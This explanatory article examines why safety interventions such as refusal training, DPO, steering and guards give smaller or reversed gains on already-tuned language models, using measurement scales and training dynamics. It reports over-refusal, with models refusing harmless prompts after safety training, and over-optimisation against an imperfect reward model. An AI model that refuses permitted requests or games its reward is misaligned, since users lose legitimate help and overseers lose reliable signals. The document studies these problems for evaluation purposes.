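# Why safety interventions give diminishing or reversed returns on models already tuned

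## Safety tuning, later interventions and how their effect is measured

A safety intervention is a change meant to make a language model less likely to produce harmful output. It may alter the model's training data, its weights, its internal activity while it runs, the instructions it receives or the text that reaches the user. Researchers usually report a new intervention's effect by comparing one or a few models before and after it, and the size of the improvement depends a good deal on the starting model. A method that sharply reduces toxic text from an untuned model often does less for a model already trained for safety, and sometimes makes it worse.

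Diminishing or reversed returns matter because widely used chatbots have several safety interventions at once. Researchers have proposed several causes. A tuned model has fewer faults left to correct. The training signal that fixed the first faults can weaken or overcorrect. The internal features that a method targets may have moved or may overlap with others. One intervention can also undo the effect of another.

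### From base model to deployed system

A language model starts out as a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). This stage, called pretraining, gives the model its command of language and its knowledge, including whatever toxic or dangerous material the text contained. A base model continues the text it is given, and does not reliably answer requests or decline them.

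*Value Drifts* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as the usual next step. Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, to make such responses more likely. If some examples show refusals of harmful requests, the model learns to refuse as well as to answer.

Preference training then shifts the model towards answers that people, or models standing in for them, prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the language model's weights using the reward model's scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the other (*WildTrace*, 2026).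 Many current training recipes also include reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured safety after each training stage of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released a saved copy from each stage. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model ought to refuse, an automated judge marked 39.0% of the base model's answers unsafe. For the Instruct version, the rate was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raised it, and the final reinforcement learning stage lowered it only to 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate was 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% at the end. Nearly all the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages reversed some of it. Those stages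 serve many purposes besides safety, so the rise is poor evidence about preference training as a safety method, but it does show that further training doesn't always make a model safer.

At deployment the weights stay fixed, and developers add safeguards around them. A system prompt places standing instructions before the user's message. A guard is a separate model that checks prompts or answers and can block them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two products with identical weights, one with stricter safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the Astra model's safeguards as refusals learned in training, then classifiers that monitor the running system, then offline detection of abuse.

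### What each kind of intervention changes

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien et al., 2024) defines an intervention as having four parts: an operation that turns one model into another, settings that control its strength, a loss that specifies what the operation should achieve, and a criterion for judging success. This definition covers updates to the model itself. This section also includes prompts and guards, because they have the same purpose and raise the same question of what they add to an already tuned model. Interventions differ most in where they act.

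Refusal training changes a model's weights, either by fine-tuning it on harmful prompts paired with refusals or by training it on preference pairs. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, used both methods. Their harmful preference pairs rank a refusal above a harmful completion. One set of benign pairs ranks a helpful answer above a refusal, to stop the model from declining everything.

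Detoxification aims to reduce insults, slurs and threats in generated text, whether or not a user asked for them. The term refers to the goal more than to any one technique. Some methods retrain the model on cleaner text or edit the parts of the network that promote toxic words. Others dampen activations, or leave the network unchanged and lower the probability of toxic words as the model picks each token.

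Steering changes activations, the numbers that the network computes for each input. A researcher finds a direction in activation space along which some behaviour varies, then adds or removes that direction while the model runs. For refusal, researchers usually find the direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the model returns to its old behaviour once the steering stops.

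Knowledge editing changes weights to replace a particular fact. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested MEMIT, a popular editor, alongside plain fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Safety editing uses the same approach to replace a model's response to a harmful request. Unlearning changes weights to remove knowledge. Gradient ascent does this by making the unwanted text less likely, while representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the weights to disturb the model's internal representations of the dangerous subject. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge with four options per question, the ideal score after unlearning is 25%, the score expected from guessing.

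A guard acts only on the main model's outputs, letting each answer through or replacing it. Some guards, such as the activation classifiers that OpenAI added with GPT-5.6, take the main model's activations as input but don't change them.

An intervention that changes a model's weights also changes the starting point for every later intervention. Steering and guards are easy to switch off, but a steering direction extracted from one version of a model, or a guard tuned to that version's behavior, may work poorly on the next version.

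### Measures of harm and of caution

The toxicity rate is the share of a model's outputs that a classifier scores as toxic, usually meaning that the score is above a fixed threshold. It suits base models because measuring it only requires giving the model text to continue.

The most common measure for models that answer requests is attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts, often disguised ones, that get a harmful answer. The rate depends on the set of prompts as much as on the model. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, gave Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct 200 harmful English requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and none succeeded. When the requests were translated into dozens of other languages, the average success rate was 13.7%.

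Harmful-prompt refusal (H) is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model refuses. The attack success rate is not simply 100 minus H, because a response that doesn't refuse may still be useless to an attacker. Annotators in the study by Zbib and colleagues examined 44 responses that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt. They classed 25 as harmful, 9 as a mix of refusal and some leaked help, 6 as confused or irrelevant, and 4 as redirecting the user to something safe. The gap between 100 minus H and the attack success rate could be even wider for a base model, which may continue the text of the question instead of answering it.

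A more serious defect of H is that a useless program can get a perfect score. A program that replies "I can't help with that" to every prompt has an H of 100, and its attack success rate and toxicity rate are both 0, the best possible score on all three measures. Its benign refusal (B), the share of harmless prompts that it refuses, is also 100, which reveals the problem. The difficult cases for B are harmless prompts that look dangerous. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) contrasts "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?"

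Real models can behave almost like that program. Zbib and colleagues fine-tuned five Arabic-capable models on refusals alone (the models are described in the study as base models, but they had already been instruction-tuned). H reached its ceiling within a few training steps, so the training would have looked successful if only H had been measured. But B also climbed towards total refusal, passing 80 by step 10 in three models and by step 30 in the other two.

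Released models show the same problem in a milder form. Neuwinger and colleagues found an attack success rate of 0.4% on translated HarmBench prompts for both Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, but Qwen refused 3.5% of the matching harmless prompts and GPT-OSS refused 31.8%. Some of these refusals may be defensible, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. However, doubtful labels cannot explain a ninefold difference between two models given the same prompts.

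*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) combines H and B into a single score, F1, which is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of refused prompts that were harmful. F1 penalises over-refusal, but very different models can get the same score. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the program that refuses everything has values of 1 and 0.5, for an F1 of about 0.67. A model that refuses half the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones has values of 0.5 and 1, and the same F1. Zbib and colleagues keep the two rates separate and treat each (B, H) pair as an operating point. One point beats another outright only if it is at least as good on both rates and better on one.

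All of these rates count yes-or-no events, so they miss a shift in the model's inclination that stops short of changing its answer. The decision margin picks up such shifts. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) computes it for a prompt x from one refusal and one helpful answer:

margin(x) = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x)

A positive margin means that the model gives the refusal the higher probability. Suppose training moves the margin on a harmful prompt from −5 to −1. The model still favours compliance and H may not change, but the odds of the refusal relative to the answer have risen by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The margin can also keep growing after H has reached its limit. However, the margin depends on the two texts chosen. A long answer has a lower total probability than a short refusal simply because it contains more tokens, so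 a single margin means little by itself, and it is more useful to compare two models on the same pair of texts. *Steering to Say No* (2026) avoids the length problem by using only the first token of the response and comparing the probability of refusal-related words, such as "Sorry" and "I", with that of all other words. This adds some noise, because many cooperative answers also begin with "I".

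### Marginal return

With a measure M in hand, the marginal return of an intervention is the change that it makes to one particular model:

marginal return = M(model with the intervention) − M(model without it)

A positive number is an improvement for H, while a negative number is an improvement for B, toxicity rate and attack success rate. The formula takes both the intervention and the starting model as inputs, so the same method can have different returns on different models.

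Returns can be smaller on safer models even when the intervention involves no training. Anthropic tested its models on harmful requests with no system prompt and with the prompt from its consumer chat product. The prompt raised the share of harmless responses from 94.67% to 99.53% for Claude Fable 5.1, a gain of 4.86 points, and from 96.34% to 98.54% for Claude Opus 5, a gain of 2.20 points. Fable 5.1 began with more failures to remove, which may account for much of the difference. Refusals of benign requests also rose for both models, by 0.34 and 0.38 points.

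Subtracting one measurement from the other isolates the intervention's effect only if nothing else changes between them. Latif and colleagues switched the "thinking" mode of Qwen3-1.7B on and off without changing its weights, and the unsafe rate of its final answers was 31.7% with thinking off and 40.8% with it on. A researcher who measured the original model in one mode and the altered model in the other could mistake that gap for the effect of an intervention. Judges add error too. The automated judge Zbib and colleagues used agreed with the settled human labels on 88.7% of responses, so a return of one or two percentage points is doubtful unless the judge errs in the same way on the original and altered models.

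Comparing an intervention's returns across starting models can give four outcomes. In an invented example, an intervention raises H on a base model from 20 to 50 and leaves B at 5. Developers then apply the same intervention to a tuned model with H = 60 and B = 5.

| Outcome on the tuned model | H | B | Return on H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effect | 60 → 90 | 5 → 5 | +30, as on the base model |
| Diminishing return | 60 → 68 | 5 → 5 | +8 |
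| Reversed return | 60 → 52 | 5 → 5 | −8 |
| Gain with a side cost | 60 → 90 | 5 → 25 | +30, while B worsens by 20 |

A reversed return is easy to confuse with a harmful side effect, because something gets worse in both. A return is reversed when the intervention worsens the measure it was supposed to improve. A harmful side effect is a loss on a different measure, and it can accompany either a full or a diminished gain on the intended one.

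Safety interventions often have side effects, such as more refusals of harmless requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra avoided this, handling unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. The developers of Apertus 1.5, an open model, evaluated a checkpoint after each of four post-training stages to measure each stage's contribution. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts climbed sharply through the alignment stages. Neuwinger and colleagues compared the finished 8B model with the previous version and found that attack success on translated HarmBench prompts fell from 10.1% to 1.9%, while benign refusal rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. Whether that is a good trade depends on the use. Zbib and colleagues point out that an assistant that must answer sensitive but legitimate questions may need a low B, while a moderation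 system may put a high H first.

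## How much of a smaller gain comes from having less left to fix

The simplest explanation for a diminishing return is that earlier safety training has left little unsafe output to remove. If a tuned model gives unsafe answers to 5% of harmful prompts, no later intervention can lower that rate by more than 5 percentage points. The same method can produce a much larger drop in a base model that starts at 50%, even if it removes the same share of unsafe answers from both. This is called a floor effect, because the possible gain is limited by how far the rate can fall before it reaches zero.

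### How the scale changes the verdict

The odds of an unsafe answer are its probability divided by the probability of a safe one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A 50% unsafe rate has log-odds of 0, and a 5% rate has log-odds of −2.94. This scale suits language models because they compute a score for every possible next token and convert the scores into probabilities with an exponential function. Adding a constant to one token's score therefore shifts that token's log-odds by a fixed amount, whatever they were before.

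Suppose an intervention lowers the log-odds L of an unsafe answer by 2 on every model. The rate of unsafe answers is p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), and the odds ratio is the odds after the intervention divided by the odds before it.

| Starting model | Unsafe rate | Fall in points | Relative fall | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% → 11.9% | 38.1 | 76% | 0.135 |
| Tuned | 5% → 0.7% | 4.3 | 86% | 0.135 |

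Measured in percentage points, the intervention's effect is almost nine-tenths smaller on the tuned model. In relative terms the effect is slightly larger there, and the odds ratio is the same. Medical trials that combine two treatments raise the same problem. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, point out that if neither treatment changes the other's effect on one scale, it will appear to do so on a different scale. The same applies to safety training and a later intervention, so a claim of diminishing returns means little unless the researcher states the scale.

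A company deciding whether to add a safeguard should look at percentage points, because they show how many unsafe answers it would prevent. In the example, that is about 381,000 per million harmful requests on the base model and 43,000 on the tuned one. The relative fall is more useful for estimating an attacker's effort. On the tuned model, the average number of attempts per success rises from 20 to about 141. Log-odds are usually the best starting point for a researcher asking whether tuning has changed how strongly the intervention acts. *Annual Research Review*, which deals with developmental disorders, likewise recommends absolute differences for public health and a multiplicative scale for its own questions about mechanism.

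Log-odds are not always the right scale for comparing how an intervention works on different models, though. A guard that catches 80% of unsafe answers from any model would lower the unsafe answer rate from 50% to 10% on an untuned model and from 5% to 1% on a tuned one. The relative reduction is the same, but the odds ratios are 0.11 and 0.19, so the guard looks weaker on the tuned model when measured in log-odds.

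The three scales also give different results on real data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text after removing every document whose toxicity score was above a very low threshold. They then added the same output filter to both. The share of toxic prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 87% to 31% for the ordinary model and from 41% to 8% for the cleaner one. The filter therefore did less for the cleaner model in percentage points (33 against 56) and somewhat less in log-odds (an odds ratio of 0.13 against 0.07), but more in relative terms (80% against 64%).

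*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) covers a wider range of starting toxicity rates. One of the tested methods, reward-augmented decoding (RAD), uses a second model's scores to make toxic words less likely as the language model writes. A prompt counted as toxic if any of three continuations scored above 0.5 for toxicity. At one RAD strength, the results on two sets of prompts were as follows.

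| Prompts | Model | Toxic rate | Fall in points | Relative fall | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttaQ | Llama 3.1-8B | 10.1% → 3.0% | 7.1 | 70% | 0.28 |
| AttaQ | GPT-2 Large | 7.2% → 1.5% | 5.7 | 79% | 0.20 |
| AttaQ | Gemma 2-2B | 5.8% → 1.4% | 4.4 | 76% | 0.23 |
| AttaQ | Qwen3-4B | 1.6% → 0.4% | 1.2 | 75% | 0.25 |
| Challenging | GPT-2 Large | 63.9% → 12.0% | 51.9 | 81% | 0.08 |
| Challenging | Llama 3.1-8B | 61.7% → 14.1% | 47.6 | 77% | 0.10 |
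| Challenging | Gemma 2-2B | 58.8% → 12.1% | 46.7 | 79% | 0.10 |
| Challenging | Qwen3-4B | 29.5% → 8.8% | 20.7 | 70% | 0.23 |

RAD cuts toxic output by 1.2 to 51.9 points across the four models, but the relative reduction stays between 70% and 81%. How much toxic output each model produced to begin with accounts for nearly all the variation in points. At this setting, RAD behaves more like a guard that removes a fixed share of toxic output than like a fixed shift in log-odds. Saglam and Kalogerias describe all four models as pretrained, with no safety alignment, so a pattern that looks like diminishing returns can appear without any safety training.

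Having less left to fix doesn't fully explain the smaller gain in their data. When they sampled more randomly and drew 25 continuations per prompt, RAD at the same strength cut GPT-2 Large's toxic rate from 99.1% to 48.5%, but Qwen3-4B's only from 63.7% to 61.7%. Qwen still had plenty of toxic output to remove, so the method must have worked less well on it.

### Measuring rates close to zero

Most safety studies use a language model as the judge of whether an answer is unsafe, and the judge's false alarms matter most when unsafe answers are rare. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the effect of judge errors on a measured rate. For unsafe answers, their result becomes

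measured rate = f + (1 − f − m) × true rate

where f is the share of safe answers that the judge flags and m is the share of unsafe answers that it misses. If f is 2%, a perfectly safe model still gets a measured unsafe rate of about 2%.

Suppose the judge in the worked example also misses 10% of unsafe answers. The intervention then lowers the base model's measured rate from 46% to 12.5%, and the tuned model's from 6.4% to 2.6%. In log-odds, the measured shifts are −1.8 and −0.9. The true shift was −2 on both models, so judge error alone makes the intervention look half as strong on the tuned model.

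These error rates are realistic. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automated evaluator against human labels on 600 responses. The evaluator missed 23.6% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe ones, rising to 7.6% for safe responses about chemical threats. With the overall error rates, the formula overstates any true rate of unsafe responses below about 9% and understates any rate above it, so a well-tuned model looks less safe than it is and an unsafe base model looks safer.

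Researchers can correct for the errors by having people label a sample of answers, estimating f and m from it, and solving the formula for the true rate. However, Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against using the same error estimates for two models. In a case study on biology questions, one judge's score for distinguishing right from wrong answers (1 − f − m, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless) was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Sharing a correction can then produce a confident estimate of the difference between the models that has the wrong sign, as it did in Fiedler's data.

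The accuracy of safety judges also varies from model to model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with human labels on 6,642 responses that another automatic judge had marked as harmful. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the model and the type of attack. The sample leaves out the many plain refusals that are easy to judge, so accuracy on ordinary output should be higher. Still, tuning changes how a model phrases its answers, so there is good reason to estimate the judge's errors separately for the base and tuned versions.

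A judge's errors distort a comparison less when its error rates are the same in every condition. *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a steering method on audio-input models, used a judge that flagged as unsafe 43 of 314 answers that people considered safe and missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones. The paper concludes that its reported improvement is, if anything, too small. The formula supports that conclusion for a difference in points if the judge's error rates are the same with and without steering.

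In 2021, Welbl and colleagues found that automatic toxicity scores differed from human judgement. Human raters agreed that the detoxified models were less toxic on average, but after strong detoxification, most of the continuations that the classifier scored as very likely toxic were false alarms. Of the most heavily filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues questioned whether further improvement was meaningful once the measured rate had reached 0.01 or less.

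As truly unsafe answers become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the answers a classifier flags, even if the classifier gets no worse. In the worked example, that share rises from 2% for the untreated base model to 76% for the tuned model after the intervention.

Small samples are another problem. At an unsafe rate of 0.7%, a test of 250 prompts yields about two unsafe answers on average, and roughly one test in six yields none. Even 1,000 prompts can be too few. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) reports a toxicity rate of 0.2% for one instruct model on randomly chosen prompts, which is two outputs in 1,000.

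A researcher needs about 27 prompts per condition to detect the fall from 50% to 11.9%, and about 280 to detect the fall from 5% to 0.7%. These figures come from the sample-size formula that Walter and Belo use, with the usual 5% significance and 80% power. Estimating the size of the effect takes more prompts. With 250 per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the log-odds shift runs from about −2.5 to −1.5 on the base model, but from about −3.6 to −0.4 on the tuned one. The second interval is so wide that a researcher couldn't tell a full effect from one half as strong.

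### Testing on harder prompts

Many detoxification studies avoid this floor effect by choosing prompts that are more likely to cause failures. Saglam and Kalogerias kept only 1,199 "challenging" prompts from a standard set of about 100,000, because toxicity on the rest was already low. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) uses a subset of about the same size and cites earlier work for the choice. On BOLD, by contrast, a set of 23,679 milder prompts, Qwen3-4B's toxic rate rounded to zero before any intervention, so no method could improve it.

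Selecting challenging prompts raises the starting rate, which increases the gain in points. For Llama 3.1-8B, the same RAD setting gained 7.1 points on AttaQ and 47.6 on the challenging prompts. The 47.6-point gain is a poor guide to the benefit in everyday use because such prompts are rare. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced the full set, identifies 1,225 prompts that led all five of its unmodified models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, to produce at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9.

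Some of those prompts will have qualified through an unlucky sample, so rerunning the same models should give somewhat lower toxicity even without an intervention (regression to the mean). Comparing the new method's results with old published scores would make this drop look like an effect of the method. Saglam and Kalogerias avoided this by running the untreated models again.

The choice of prompts can also distort a comparison between base and tuned models. If researchers choose prompts on which the base model fails, the base model is guaranteed room to improve but the tuned model is not, which exaggerates how much smaller the tuned model's gain is in points. Choosing prompts on which the tuned model fails creates the opposite bias. Choosing the prompts in advance from a third model's failures is fairer.

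### Separating headroom from a loss of effect

A better test applies the same intervention to the base and tuned versions of one model, which gives four conditions to measure. If L is the log-odds of an unsafe answer, then

loss of effect = [L(tuned + intervention) − L(tuned)] − [L(base + intervention) − L(base)]

The loss of effect is the size of the base model's shift minus the size of the tuned model's. If it is zero, headroom alone can explain a smaller gain in points. If it is positive, the intervention moves the tuned model less. For example, shifts of −2 on the base model and −1.2 on the tuned one give a loss of 0.8.

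The same reasoning can divide an observed difference into parts, even without the full design. Anthropic's system prompt, described in the previous section, improved Claude Fable 5.1 by 4.86 points and Claude Opus 5 by 2.20. It removed 91% of Fable's harmful responses, and the same percentage reduction would have improved Opus 5 by 3.34 points. Fable's higher starting rate of harmful responses therefore accounts for about 1.5 points of the 2.66-point difference, and the prompt's weaker effect on Opus 5 accounts for about 1.1.

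Researchers should test several strengths, because a single strong setting may push the tuned model's rate of harmful output so close to zero that a weakened effect looks the same as a full one. On AttaQ, the four highest RAD strengths all left Qwen3-4B with a toxic rate of 0.1% or 0.2%, at most three of 1,402 prompts, so the weaker settings are more informative. Testing a range of strengths also shows whether the same setting is effectively stronger or weaker on the tuned model, a common concern with steering.

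The test should include both harmful-prompt refusal (H) and benign refusal (B), because a tuned model has little room to improve on H but a lot of room to get worse on B. If an intervention raises the log-odds of refusal by 2 on every prompt, a tuned model with H = 95 and B = 5 gains only 4.3 points on H, reaching 99.3, while B rises 23 points to 28. The decision margin is already on a log-odds scale, so it avoids the ceiling on H.

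Averaging over prompts can make an intervention's effect look smaller than it is, even when measured in log-odds. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 95% of the time on half the prompts and 5% of the time on the other half, for an overall rate of 50%. Lowering the log-odds by 2 on every prompt reduces the two rates to 72% and 0.7%. The overall rate falls to 36%, a drop of only 0.56 in log-odds. Sampling each prompt several times and comparing results prompt by prompt avoids this error.

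### Why headroom alone cannot reverse a return

Having less left to fix can shrink a gain almost to nothing, but it cannot turn the gain into a loss. The rate always rises with the log-odds, so any fall in the log-odds lowers the rate, however slightly. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) revisits the psychologist Geoff Loftus's 1978 point that some apparent interactions disappear when the researcher changes the scale of measurement. The diminishing return in the worked example is one of these. A reversed return cannot be removed this way, because no change of scale that keeps the values in order can turn a rise into a fall. A genetics paper, *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, makes the same exception for a gene whose effect changes sign between environments.

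When a model's rate of harmful output is already near zero, an apparent reversal may come from noise or judge error. In Saglam and Kalogerias's AttaQ results for Qwen3-4B, the toxic rate rose from 0.1% to 0.2% when RAD's strength was increased from 100 to 300, a difference of one or two prompts.

Having less left to fix can, however, expose harm that an intervention was already doing. Suppose an intervention lowers the log-odds of an unsafe answer by 2 on plain harmful prompts but raises them by 0.5 on disguised ones, and a test contains equal numbers of each. A base model with unsafe rates of 80% on plain prompts and 20% on disguised ones improves from 50% to 32% overall. A tuned model that starts at 1% and 20% has almost nothing to gain on the plain prompts, so its overall rate rises from 10.5% to 14.7%. In both models the unsafe rate on disguised prompts rises from 20% to about 29%, but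 in the base model the improvement on plain prompts outweighs that rise.

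## Why the same training signal weakens or overshoots on a tuned model

A tuned model has less left to fix, so its gain in percentage points would be smaller even if training updated every model equally strongly. Training rarely does so, because it computes each update from the model's current output, so earlier safety training changes the size of later updates. Some training methods almost stop updating a model that already refuses harmful requests. Others start again at full strength and can train the model past the point where more training helps.

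### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers by lowering the loss −log p for each token, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The derivative of this loss with respect to the token's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, is p − 1. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) describes the gradient as a prediction error, the model's probabilities minus the target probabilities. If the target is a refusal token, a model that gives it a probability of 0.5 gets a signal of size 0.5. A tuned model that already gives it 0.98 gets a signal of size 0.02, which is 25 times weaker.

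This is a real loss of effect because the shift in log-odds itself shrinks, and the headroom effect adds to it. A small change in log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times that change, and this factor falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.02 at p = 0.98. Huang and colleagues derive a factor of the same form for whole answers, the chance that an answer is safe times the chance that it isn't. With both effects, the same example raises the tuned model's refusal probability by about 1/320 as much.

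The training signal weakens only on text the model already predicts. Suppose a tuned model nearly always opens its refusals with "Sorry", while the new examples open with "I can't". The model gives "I" a low probability, so the signal to change its wording is strong even though it already refuses.

A small gradient doesn't guarantee a small update either. Developers usually train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If every gradient in a dataset shrinks together, Adam largely cancels the shrinkage, so a run on refusals alone can keep changing the weights after the model has stopped making mistakes. This may partly explain why, in the refusal-only runs of Zbib and colleagues, refusal of benign prompts kept rising after refusal of harmful prompts had reached its ceiling. In a mixed dataset, refusals the model has already learned contribute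 little to the update, because most of it comes from examples the model still gets wrong.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy, the reference model. For each pair of answers, its loss depends on a reward margin m:

m = β × [log(p(preferred) / p_ref(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected))]

Here p is an answer's probability under the model in training, p_ref is its probability under the reference model, and β is a constant. The loss is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m), so each pair's gradient is scaled by σ(−m). This weight is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.018 at m = 4. The signal therefore weakens within a single run, much as it does in supervised fine-tuning.

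When the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one complies, m equals β times the increase in the decision margin over the reference model's. Developers usually take the tuned model as the reference for a second run, which resets m to 0 and the weight to 0.5. A model with a decision margin of +40 then starts with the same weight as one at −40. With β = 0.1, the margin must rise by another 40 before the weight falls to 0.018. If the developers instead kept an earlier reference model with a margin of 0, the model at +40 would start the new run at m = 4, and training would hardly change it.

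*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, as different losses on the same margin, m. IPO's loss, (m − 1)², pulls the margin back once it passes 1, and SLiC's loss, max(0, 1 − m), stops increasing it at that point. Both limit how far one run pushes the margin, but a new run with a new reference starts again from m = 0.

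### A perfect training score on an unsafe model

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, report three failed attempts to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests with DPO. Two used the first-generation model. One of these trained it on preference pairs from an existing dataset, and it over-optimised without becoming safer. The other paired good refusals with harmful answers the model itself had written. After 153 training steps, the average reward margin was 1.03 and accuracy on the training pairs was close to 100%, yet the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts and none of four prompts from its training set.

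Both results can hold because of how m is defined. DPO accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive m, so it measures only how often the decision margin has risen from its value in the reference model. With β = 0.1, a reward margin of 1.03 is a rise of 10.3 in the decision margin. Most of the rise came from the refusals, whose log-probability went up by 8.5 on average, equivalent to making a refusal about 5,000 times more likely. A model that starts at a decision margin of −40 would still be near −30 after such a change, and would still comply. Menezes and colleagues add that DPO scores two fixed texts, whereas what a model writes depends largely on the first token it generates.

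The third attempt used about 28,400 ready-made pairs and a second preference dataset on the second-generation model, again without changing its safety. Before dedicated safety training, that model handled only about 1% to 3% of 218 harmful prompts safely, and supervised fine-tuning on refusals later raised this to 97.2%. The failures therefore show that the training metric was saturated, but they are not evidence about models with little left to gain. There was still some training signal, since the DPO weight at a margin of 1.03 is 0.26, about half its starting value. The sample was also only 16 prompts, so zero refusals would be compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 20%. DPO can also fail in the opposite way, making the output less toxic while leaving the vectors that promote toxic words in the network.

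### Group-based reinforcement learning

Group-based reinforcement learning samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each one and makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. If all the answers get the same score, the prompt provides no training signal. Suppose the algorithm samples eight answers per prompt and a scorer marks each as safe or unsafe. When half of a model's answers are safe, all eight get the same score in fewer than 1% of groups. This rises to about 92% of groups when 99% of answers are safe (0.99⁸), and to above 99% when 99.9% are safe.

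The remaining groups can still give a strong signal. Common versions of the method divide each answer's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation. A single unsafe answer among eight then gets a value of about −2.6, compared with −1 for each unsafe answer in an evenly split group. Training a tuned model slows mainly because informative prompts are rare, so developers can recover much of the lost signal by choosing prompts on which the model still sometimes fails.

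With finely graded scores, eight safe answers rarely tie, so nearly every group produces a training signal, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even tiny differences. When all the answers are safe, those differences may reflect length or tone more than safety, but training still reinforces the higher-scoring answers.

### Over-optimising against an imperfect score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a model is optimised too far against an imperfect score. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as true quality. They then trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, to imitate its preferences, and optimised language models against these imitations.

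One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the imitation scores highest. They measured how far this moves the output from the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that is 0 when they match. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality followed

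gain = d(a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the law gives these values.

| Distance d | Total gain | Change from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | +0.7 |
| 3 | 2.1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 2.4 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | +0.1 |
| 6 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 2.1 | −0.3 |

Returns diminish from the first step and reverse after d = 5. Safety training that goes too far often makes the model refuse harmless prompts.

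The values of a and b here are only illustrative. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, a distance of about 3.2. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning reaches larger distances, and its gains fitted a different curve, d(a − b log d). It also uses much more KL divergence for the same improvement, so the same distance represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

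Gao and colleagues link the constants a and b to different faults in the reward model. Random errors waste part of the optimisation, which lowers a. The b term reflects the reward model's unreliable scores on answers unlike any in its training data. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so optimisation could go further before quality fell.

When Gao and colleagues optimised language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, the larger one started with higher true quality and improved less. True quality peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting model in both cases. The comparison concerns model size, not safety tuning, but it is a reason not to assume that a better model can safely be optimised further than a weaker one.

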